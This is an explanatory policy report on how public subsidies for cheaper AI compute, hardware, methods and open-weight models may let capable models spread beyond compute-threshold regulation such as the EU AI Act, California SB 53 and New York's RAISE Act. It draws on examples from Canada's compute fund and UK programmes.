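# Public subsidies for efficient AI and the spread of capable models beyond compute-based oversight

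## What compute-based oversight covers and whom it misses

An efficiency subsidy is public money that lowers the cost of training or running artificial intelligence (AI), either by paying users' bills or by paying for better hardware, software or models. Governments often justify this spending as help for small companies and universities that could not otherwise afford the technology. Lawmakers in the European Union and some US states have begun to identify potentially dangerous AI models by their training compute, the amount of computing work used to train them. Companies that run large models for customers also watch for misuse on their own servers. Both forms of oversight work best while capable AI is expensive and few organizations have it. No published study appears to have directly measured whether subsidies help capable models spread to places where neither form works, so any answer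 has to combine related measurements with inference.

In a hypothetical case, a ten-person firm that handles insurance claims uses a public grant for digital equipment to buy a workstation with a good graphics card. An employee downloads a publicly available language model and uses it to read claim letters. The firm did not train the model, so it has no duties under a law about training. It sends no data to an AI company, so no company's abuse team would notice if someone in the office began asking the model for help with fraud. The grant office knows that the firm bought a computer but not which model runs on it. Nobody has done anything improper, and the grant was intended for firms like this one.

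### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for calculating with them. To train the model, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it, split into word fragments called tokens, and software adjusts the weights a little each time the model predicts the next token badly. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, which anyone with a copy of the weights can do without the developer's help. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights, as in the insurance firm's case.

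Engineers count the work of both training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A FLOP count is a total, unlike chip speed, which is a rate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled.

A rule of thumb gives the total for the main training run:

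training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token, and the software then does about four more operations per parameter as it works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. (Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for them only the active parameters count.) A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Inference needs only the first two operations per parameter, so a thousand-token reply from the same model takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, some 45 billion times less than training, and a good graphics card can produce it in well under a minute.

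Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, training the 8-billion-parameter model on a single chip would take 73 years. In practice, chips run well below full speed, and developers use thousands of them at once. The insurance firm can run its model all day, although it could never have trained it.

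### The legal thresholds in December 2026

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The EU's AI Act has two. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) briefly lists the provider's duties, which are to document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

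The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Article 52 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

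A provider whose model is above the 10²⁵ threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk, according to a summary of the Commission's guidelines by Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it (European Commission, *Article 51*). The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. For models that underlie AI agents, the European Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

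Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons. The version consolidated on 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to anything by April 2026.

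California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and also sorts developers by size. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires any developer of such a "frontier model" to publish a short transparency report at release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report regularly on risks from their own internal use of the models. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with the first review due by 1 January 2027.

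New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, following final amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's threshold and most of its duties but shortens the deadline for ordinary incident reports to 72 hours. It also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and all of Empire AI, a consortium that runs a shared, partly state-funded computer for researchers. The state will therefore subsidise compute for researchers it exempts from the compute rule. The exemption probably matters little at present, since few academic projects come near 10²⁶ operations.

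The United States has no federal compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10²⁶ operations in 2023, but President Trump revoked it. In June 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described a draft federal bill that closely followed the state laws. Two months later, a commentary in Fortune (2026) said Congress was still divided over whether states should keep the power to legislate on AI.

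How many models exceed these thresholds is uncertain, because many developers no longer publish the figures needed for the rule of thumb. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. The 33 came from twelve developers, by a count of its list. Only two models had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Where Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, its method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so models near a threshold could fall on either side.

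Estimates for the period since then rely on forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a cautious estimate of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. The most likely figures for December 2026 are therefore tens of models above the American threshold and rather more above the European one.

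| Training compute (FLOP) | Years of work for one A100 at full speed | What sits there |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 10 | EU line for a general-purpose model |
| 7.2 × 10²³ | 73 | A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | California's and New York's threshold |
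| 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 47,000 | Grok-3 (Epoch AI's estimate) |

### Three kinds of sight

Compute thresholds let authorities see large training runs, but not how people use a model or where the chips are. An actor can be visible in one of these three ways without being visible in the other two.

Authorities learn of large training runs mainly from developers' own reports. The Commission can act on a model that nobody reported, but only if it learns of the model some other way. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies could confirm a developer's figures from their own records without revealing trade secrets, which would make false reporting harder. Compute-based oversight misses anyone who trains below the compute threshold or only runs models, and most firms that adapt other people's models. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself used, so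 a company that downloads a huge model and trains it a little further appears to take on no duties.

Use is visible when it passes through a provider's servers. A company that sells access to its own model can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A cloud company that only rents out machines knows who the customer is and how much they use, but may not know what they are doing. If the insurance firm's grant had paid for credits with either kind of company, that company would have a record of the firm as a customer. Metered access is subsidised use of a cloud or public computer whose operator knows who the user is and how much they use.

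*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the most systematic account of what oversight at this stage could do, rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already have in production. The ratings assume a cooperative provider and a user of low or medium skill, and no mechanism held up against a state that runs the model itself. The evidence also comes from commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on local hardware as a gap in coverage. Every legal threshold regime Ansari surveys attaches duties to training and none to inference, so any monitoring of inference is largely a matter of company policy.

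Authorities have the least visibility into chips. Executive Order 14110 required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, as Heim and Koessler mention, but that requirement ended with the order. US export licensing still gives officials some view of who buys advanced chips abroad. Neither measure was meant to cover a single workstation, and a graphics card that can run a small language model is the same one people buy for video games.

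An unmonitored actor is anyone who trains a model below a compute threshold or, like the insurance firm, runs one where no provider or authority can see its use. The term is not a claim about intent. Most unmonitored actors are surely ordinary firms, students and researchers, but nobody has counted them, so this is an inference from how lawmakers drew the lines. California's legislature, for example, wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". For training, Epoch AI's counts give a rough proportion. By May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP and 33 above 10²⁵, the line for systemic risk, so about nine in ten of these larger models fell below that line. Nobody has even a rough count for inference.

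Regulators can lose track of how a model is used even if it exceeds a compute threshold. Llama 3.1-405B was trained with nearly four times the European compute threshold, and Meta published its weights. The law can place duties on Meta, but it gives no one a way to see what people who downloaded the model do with it.

### Is training compute a good proxy for risk?

The case for compute thresholds is largely practical. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is easy to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can check it afterwards. Using less compute to stay under a threshold generally makes a model less capable, which limits the gain from evasion. Because compute also tracks spending, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to organisations that can spend millions of dollars on one training run and exempts small companies, universities and individual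 researchers. Test results and risk estimates would measure danger better, but they are harder to obtain and often available only once the model exists.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and the best-known critic, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. According to Ansari, Hooker holds that the relation between training compute and risk changes, that risk does not rise steadily with compute, and that measuring training compute leaves out what people do with a model after training. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper raised real difficulties but misjudged the purpose of thresholds.

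The more detailed objection came in 2025 from writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, who do not oppose compute metrics. When the EU drafted its Act, they write, the initial run on general text (pre-training) took 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably meant a better model. Developers then found ways to add capability using less compute, such as reasoning training, in which a model practises long chains of problem-solving and learns from the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o 50%. The writers estimate that the extra training took probably less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though they acknowledge they are guessing that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Part of the gain also came from letting o1 think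 for longer when answering. Similarly, DeepSeek made R1-Zero with reasoning training that used a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

Counting compute better would not fully solve this problem, because every operation carries the same weight in the total, whether it adds a lot of capability or hardly any. The EU and California already include later training in their totals. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training because later training was so small, usually around 1% of the pre-training figure. A year later, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, which undercuts that recommendation.

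The compute total omits some work. Reward models, separate models that grade another model's answers during training, can take a great deal of compute to build and run, but the article finds that existing rules leave them out. Distillation, the training of a student model on a stronger teacher's outputs, is also hard to count. Giving a model web search, a place to run code and software that strings its steps together can make it far more capable without further training. OpenAI's o3, for example, did much better with tools than without them. The Commission can designate models based on their autonomy and tool use, which partly addresses this gap, but only for models it already knows about.

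Extra inference can also substitute for training. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it makes many attempts or reasons at length. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The user must pay for the extra inference every time, which is one reason subsidies for running models deserve as much attention here as subsidies for training them.

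The usual reply is that a compute filter only has to select a manageable number of models for closer examination, so it need not measure risk precisely. The examination can then decide what each developer must do. Heim and Koessler make this argument, and Epoch AI and Google DeepMind largely accept it because they expect new capabilities to keep appearing first among the models with the most compute. Such a filter is useful for catching a dangerous capability when it first appears, but much less useful for tracking who has that capability two years later, when a smaller model may have it. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

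Cheaper AI could justify either raising or lowering a compute threshold. If a subsidy lowers the price of each operation, more developers can afford 10²⁵ FLOP, and more of them come under the Act. If it pays for better algorithms, developers need fewer operations for the same result, and a model that would once have exceeded the threshold falls below it. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, and a growing number of modest developers above it as a reason to raise it. France and Germany have pressed only the second argument. A higher threshold would spare their firms, but it would also widen the range of models that nobody has to report.

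A threshold can still provide time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that if new capabilities appear first in a few closely watched models, governments and companies can study them and prepare defences before they spread. How much time they have depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed frontier model and appearing in some other class of models, such as those that fit on the insurance firm's workstation. If the lag is several years, a threshold that misses the workstation is tolerable. If it is a few months, moving the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ or back would make little difference to what the firm can run.

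## What governments pay for

The insurance firm in the hypothetical case bought its workstation with a general equipment grant. It would not have qualified for Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, now worth 1 billion Canadian dollars, which pays only for cloud services and only for companies that develop AI products. The limit to cloud services has a side effect on oversight, because it keeps the subsidised work on machines whose operator has a record of the customer.

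Governments subsidise cheaper AI in four main ways. They pay for time on cloud or public computers, fund research into cheaper hardware and methods, buy from or invest in companies that make AI cheaper, and support open-weight models. One programme can do several of these, and British programmes often do.

The benefits of some subsidies spread much further than those of others. Once a company has used an hour of processor time, no one else can use it. A published training method can be copied for free, including by people in countries that did not pay for it. A cheaper method that a company develops with public money but keeps proprietary falls between the two, because others gain only if the company chooses to sell to them.

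| What the government pays for | Example | Who can use the gain | Who becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered access | Canada's AI Compute Access Fund (C$1 billion) | The recipient, while the money lasts | The recipient, while it rents |
| Research into cheaper AI | Scaling Compute, a UK programme (nearly £100 million) | Anyone, if the results are public; otherwise customers | The research teams, but not later users |
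| Purchases and shares | The UK's AI procurement scheme (£180 million) | The company and its customers | The company, but not necessarily its customers |
| Open-weight models | The UK's SOFAIR research lab | Anyone | The developer, but not the users |

The last column is an inference from how the programmes work, not a measurement.

### Canada's compute fund

The Canadian government announced the fund in December 2024 with C$300 million. Demand soon far exceeded that sum, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026). In May 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced the first awards, C$66 million for 44 projects. On 26 November the AI minister, Evan Solomon, named 45 more recipients, including a surveillance-technology company and a virtual health-care service. That brought the total to more than C$118 million for 89 companies, an average of about C$1.3 million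 each.

Solomon also added C$700 million from the national AI strategy of June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*), so about C$880 million is still available. The first new call is for health and life sciences, with proposals due by 4 January 2027 (Telecompaper, *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*). *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) gives the programme's end date as 31 March 2030.

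A project must have between C$100,000 and C$5 million in compute costs. The government now covers up to 80% of those costs if the cloud provider is Canadian-owned, up from two-thirds in the first phase, and up to 50% otherwise. With a Canadian-owned provider, the company's own share falls from 33% to as little as 20%. At that rate, and up to the fund's limit, the same company budget buys two-thirds more compute than in the first phase and five times as much as with no subsidy.

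The definition of a Canadian provider also appears to have narrowed. The *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the federal innovation department, counted a multinational as domestic if it had a Canadian-registered entity and kept the infrastructure and data in Canada. The higher rate now depends on ownership. A start-up that rents from an American company's data centre in Montréal would have received two-thirds of its costs under the old terms and would receive at most half under the new ones. The policy may push start-ups towards smaller providers, and it is unclear whether the smaller Canadian ones have the monitoring tools that Ansari describes.

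The maximum award of C$5 million, or about US$3.6 million, would buy roughly 1.8 million hours on an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at an assumed rental price of US$2 an hour. Assuming the chips run at 40% of their top speed, the total is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 26 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model and about a quarter of its threshold for systemic risk. Newer chips could raise the total severalfold. Most recipients will use much less compute for training, since the average award is well below the maximum, projects can last years, and some of the money goes on inference. A typical recipient is therefore unmonitored in the sense that it trains below the systemic-risk threshold, even though a government department has a record of it.

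That file covers financial matters fairly thoroughly. Applicants must be Canadian for-profit companies with fewer than 500 employees, a research team in Canada and either revenue or a substantial round of venture capital. They must verify their identity to open an account, consent to a credit check and show a contract or invoice for the compute, or proof that one is in progress. They may not rent from providers based in countries that are under Canadian sanctions or raise national security concerns. The department reimburses costs only after the company pays them, and it requires annual reports on spending and technical progress. ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* page also lists regular check-ins and a final report.

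The guide has much less on the models themselves. Recipients may use the money to train a model, run one for their customers or modify an existing one, so a company could adapt someone else's open-weight model on a subsidised machine. The guide contains no safety test for the resulting model and no rule about who may use it. The closest provision lists an understanding of AI regulation in Canada and abroad as part of a strong proposal. These terms date from June 2025, and the department may have added conditions for the new phase.

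The guide doesn't mention any duty to publish either. ISED claims no ownership of what companies develop, but applicants must submit a plan for protecting their intellectual property and ensuring the benefits reach Canada. The department may waive repayment for some recipients if they register significant intellectual property in Canada. These terms have an economic purpose, but they also give companies a reason to keep their models private, which makes the gains harder for others to copy.

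A company that trains a model on a rented machine can still download the weights and run them on its own hardware, or sell copies to customers who do the same. The provider's records would show that someone used many processors for several weeks and then stopped. The company's annual report might describe the model, but ISED would not see what people asked the model to do.

The visibility the fund adds also depends on what recipients would have done without it. The fund makes a company newly visible to a cloud provider only if the company would otherwise have bought its own servers. Many recipients were probably going to rent anyway, since applicants need a compute contract signed or in progress, and for them the fund adds only a government file.

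### Public computers and vouchers

The UK gives researchers, start-ups and public services time on a group of state-funded supercomputers called the AI Research Resource. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, which announced a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan on 8 June 2026, promised £750 million for another national AI supercomputer, due in 2030. It also doubled the public compute for companies that the state's Sovereign AI fund has backed. A public operator is in a better position than the Canadian department to know what its users are doing, because the programs run on its own machines. That does not mean it checks, and the announcement sets out no rules on use.

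Three days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding to give open-source developers access to compute, as Saran (2026) reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*. This is the most visible form of subsidy, because the compute operator knows who trained the model and how many processor-hours it took. But if the developer then publishes the weights, those records don't show who runs the model.

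Other governments run similar programmes. The EU's AI Factories give start-ups and small companies time on public supercomputers, and the US National AI Research Resource has offered similar access to researchers and teachers since its pilot began in 2024. The IndiaAI Mission makes graphics processors available below the market price. Several Chinese local governments issue compute vouchers that companies can spend with approved providers. Someone has to allocate the machine time or redeem the voucher, so these programmes probably leave a record of the user, as Canada's does. They may differ from Canada's in how carefully they check identities and which uses they forbid.

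India also has advocates for using less compute. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) call access to compute the country's major constraint. They want public bodies to decide what a task requires, ask whether it needs AI, and then use the smallest model that will do the job. They argue that small, narrow systems are often easier to govern, but accept that an efficient system can still be unjust.

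That argument is sound for an organisation governing its own system. A hospital can test a small, single-task model more thoroughly than a large general-purpose one. But small models make it harder for a regulator to find risky systems from outside, because they take less compute to train and are easier to run privately. Ravindran and colleagues also propose a cap on total resource consumption, so that growing use does not cancel the savings from efficiency. They are concerned about resource use, but a subsidy that makes each answer cheaper may also lead people to ask for many more.

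### Research into cheaper hardware and methods

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has the most ambitious target. Its nearly £100 million *Scaling Compute* programme aims to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of more than 1,000. According to ARIA's funding page, this target also applies to the hardware needed to train large models. If the programme fully succeeded, a £100 million training cluster would cost £100,000, excluding electricity, data and engineers.

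This is an aim, and even measuring progress towards it is difficult because commercial chips keep improving and the standard tests keep changing. ARIA therefore has to keep recalibrating its target, and it sought a separate research team to track the changing baseline and publish the findings.

Roughly half of the money goes to the Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed where start-ups can try out new AI hardware. ARIA has committed £50 million to the lab, but some published figures include only the first payment. CommonAI (2026), the engineering group that runs the lab, describes its £16 million grant as an initial part of the £50 million. ARIA lists the lab as one of the programme's two arms, so the programme's nearly £100 million apparently includes the £50 million. Partner companies must match ARIA's support with money or technical work. The government's hardware plan adds at least £20 million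 from another budget.

According to ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab*, the lab will build a new rack (a cabinet of connected servers) every six months. Each rack will include one unproven technology, such as a new processor, memory or network, and will run AI models for real users. The lab can then compare the whole system with what companies already sell. Programme director Suraj Bramhavar argues that most of the industry pursues top performance from closed, tightly integrated systems, and that low-power chips, new kinds of networking and open-source interfaces could cut costs faster.

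Only some of these gains will be easy to copy. Anyone can build on an open-source interface, and any buyer can use a published benchmark to see which hardware is worth the money. The programme also funds software simulators that researchers can use to estimate a design's speed, power use and cost. The components may remain private property. Oriole Networks, one of the partners, makes a network that moves data between chips with light instead of electrical signals, and will deploy it with AMD, an American chip company. Competitors could learn from the test results that the network works, but not how to manufacture it.

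Compute thresholds are set in operations, so a developer that reached 10²⁵ FLOP on a £100,000 cluster would have the same duties as one that spent £100 million. ARIA also hopes to reduce dependence on the most advanced chip factories. Export licensing is practical partly because there are few such factories, so if ARIA succeeds, officials could lose some of the limited information that licensing gives them about who has advanced chips. This is an inference about a distant outcome.

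In the near term, racks belong in data centres, where most users need an account. The UK government's *AI Hardware Plan* has a broader scope and names "edge AI inference" as one of the technologies in which the country should build its own capability. Edge inference means running a model on or near the user's device, as the insurance firm does, so progress there would help unmonitored users more directly than a better rack would. The plan also includes £18 million for research on hardware security, but the stated purpose is secure deployment, and the announcement does not mention tracking who uses the chips.

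Other research seeks methods that need less computation. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, has launched the BOLD Lab, led by Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford, to find new ways of building AI that are "more efficient, more open and better aligned with human needs". Foerster argues that the UK cannot win by trying to outspend the largest technology companies. If the lab succeeds, it would make compute thresholds less effective than a cheaper chip would, because it would reduce the number of operations needed and not just their price. If the lab publishes its method, developers anywhere can use it.

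### The state as customer and shareholder

On 31 August 2026 the UK government opened the first competitions in a scheme to buy new AI technology from British companies. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes four challenges. The business and science department runs the one on compute efficiency with ARIA's lab. It is for technology meant to reduce costs for researchers and businesses. Small companies can receive some of the money upfront, and they keep the intellectual property.

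By 2 December the scheme had grown to £180 million and had its first two winners. One of them, Doubleword, received a £2 million contract to give the government access to leading open-weight models on computers in the UK. The contract, described in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), gives Doubleword 18 months to try to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. In earlier work on Isambard-AI, one of the public supercomputers, Doubleword tripled efficiency, which would cut the cost of each unit by two-thirds. If the new saving came on top of that, a unit would cost a sixth of the original amount, but the two figures may not share a baseline.

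The government benefits first, and its own use should be easy to monitor because it takes place on infrastructure in the UK under a public contract. Later customers are harder to monitor. Doubleword may sell what it develops in the UK and abroad, which is one of the scheme's aims. If it runs models for those customers on its own servers, it could watch for misuse. If it sells software for them to install, each customer can run a model at lower cost where neither Doubleword nor the government can monitor it. A rival cannot simply copy the method unless Doubleword publishes it, but anyone can download the open-weight models it applies to.

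Neither of the scheme's two announcements mentions a requirement to publish results or a limit on who may buy the technology. Contracts often contain terms that press releases leave out, so the omission is weak evidence that no such terms exist.

A government can also promise to buy hardware that nobody sells yet. The UK's hardware plan includes a £150 million advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy new inference chips if they meet an agreed specification. The chips must outperform the best existing ones, and the successful designs will go into the public AI Research Resource, where researchers will need accounts to use them. The companies that make the chips will also have a proven product to sell elsewhere, and the state's export-credit agency is exploring ways to finance British-designed hardware in overseas data centres. If the chips are sold abroad, British public money would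 help supply cheaper inference to users whom British authorities have no particular way of monitoring.

A government can also buy shares in a company, which makes it a part-owner. In April 2026 Callosum, a Cambridge start-up, became the first company in which the UK's Sovereign AI Unit took an equity stake. The unit is part of a £500 million programme, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Callosum's software splits an AI task among different makes of chip and different models, sending each part to whichever handles it best. *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper* (Dina, 2026) reports the company's claim that on complex tasks, such as operating a computer, this is twice as accurate and seven times as fast as a conventional system of graphics processors, at a quarter of the cost.

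One company, Callosum, has received several kinds of public support. ARIA invested in its $10.25 million funding round in February, the Sovereign AI Unit bought its stake in April, and the public AI fund was among the backers when the company raised $100 million in August. Callosum is also a partner in the Scaling Inference Lab. As a shareholder, the government can expect to learn about the company's finances and plans, but it won't automatically learn who Callosum's customers are, let alone what they do with the software.

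The software could also get more work out of a mixture of older and newer processors from several manufacturers. This would help a university that cannot afford many identical new chips, but also anyone trying to manage without the chips that governments watch most closely. Callosum can at least decide whom to supply as long as the software remains proprietary.

### Money for open-weight models

Some governments pay for models they intend to give away. In the UK, UKRI funds the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab alongside BOLD, to create new open-source models and reduce dependence on a few model providers. An earlier funding call, apparently for the same programme, offered up to £40 million over six years, plus access to public compute worth tens of millions of pounds, according to the UK government.

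The lab will be easy to see because it has named researchers, a public funder and an allocation on a public computer. Peer reviewers assess the proposals before the lab receives any money. As with Llama 3.1-405B, this visibility and review do not extend to people who download the finished model, and they can keep using it after the funding ends.

Gains from this form of subsidy are the easiest to copy, because the recipient publishes the finished product, not just a description of how to make it. A small company that lacks the money or skill to reproduce a training method can still download the result. The insurance firm could therefore benefit from SOFAIR's work without applying to a British research programme.

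## How cheaper compute spreads capability

Canada's fund gives a company more money to spend on compute. ARIA's hardware programme aims to get more operations from each pound, and the BOLD Lab hopes to get more performance from each operation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model from these three quantities. They drew its curves as illustrations and did not fit them to data, so the model gives the direction of each effect, but estimates of how fast each one happens have to come from other studies.

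### From money to performance

A developer invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware price performance, written f_h, converts the money into a number of operations, b. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into the performance of the finished model, p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts unseen text. A capability is something useful or harmful that the model can do as a result, such as finding a flaw in a program. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear suddenly.

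The combined function, f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i)), is compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for a given sum of money. It improves as chips get cheaper and methods get better, so for any budget i:

f_c(i) next year > f_c(i) this year

This inequality is the performance effect, meaning that a given budget buys more performance than before. It leads to the access effect, meaning that a given level of performance costs less. Suppose a developer needs at least $10 million this year to reach some level of performance. Next year, $10 million will take the developer past that level. Since spending less gives less performance, some sum below $10 million will then be enough. On a graph of performance against spending, the performance effect is the vertical gap between this year's curve and next year's, and the access effect is the horizontal gap.

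A subsidy that moves the curve therefore produces both effects. Better hardware and published methods help small developers as well as the largest companies, which can usually adopt them quickly. A grant for metered access raises i for its recipients but leaves the curve where it was, so it widens access without making the largest companies' money go further.

Pilz and colleagues give an example of how large the access effect can be. Training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

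### Three budgets over time

Pilz and colleagues examine who gains from rising compute efficiency, and when, by following three kinds of developer with fixed budgets. In an example with invented figures, a large investor spends $1 billion on a training run, a medium-sized company spends $10 million and an individual spends $100,000. Training a model with a new capability, X, would cost $10 billion today, and compute efficiency rises tenfold each year.

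After one year, training a model with capability X costs $1 billion, which only the large investor can afford. After three years, the cost has fallen to $10 million, and the medium-sized company can afford it too. The individual can afford it after five years. By then, the large investor's budget goes 100,000 times as far as it did at the start, and its newest models have capabilities well beyond X.

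The delay between any two of them depends only on the ratio of their budgets and the rate at which efficiency rises:

delay in years = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If the leading developer has a hundred times as much compute as others, and efficiency improves tenfold a year, the others can match a new capability about two years after the leader reaches it. If efficiency improved a hundredfold a year, the delay would be one year, and the leader would have half as long to study the capability before others had it.

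The leader's continuing advantage helps with defence, since a company with better models may be able to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in every field, because even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. Some risky capabilities may also never need much compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of the lowest European threshold.

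The orderly sequence assumes that every developer has a fixed budget and enough data, and can use each improvement as soon as it exists. It also assumes that developers have only the models they train themselves, and that extra performance always remains useful, so the leader never reaches a ceiling.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions quite holds. For example, OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips and probably pay less for them than outsiders do. If leaders keep improvements to themselves, they get the performance effect at once, while others get the access effect only when the improvements leak or someone rediscovers them. Publicly funded research with open results instead brings conditions closer to the assumption of equal access.

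### How fast training gets cheaper

Hardware improves fairly steadily. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that operations per dollar double about every two years, or grow 1.4-fold a year. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, but estimates of how fast range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of 230 models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of a little under 3-fold a year. The analysis covers only pre-training and measures performance by how well models predict text.

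Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated about 6-fold. Most tests are informative for only a short time, because early models all fail them and later ones all pass. The researchers therefore combined about 40 tests into one scale, on which each of some 200 models has a capability score and each test has a difficulty. They then estimated how much of the improvement among leading models came from more training compute and how much came from better software. A single score is a simplification, as the researchers acknowledge, and developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it better at other things.

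The highest figures come from an informal analysis of models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each score on a combined index of tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models strongly influence the result.

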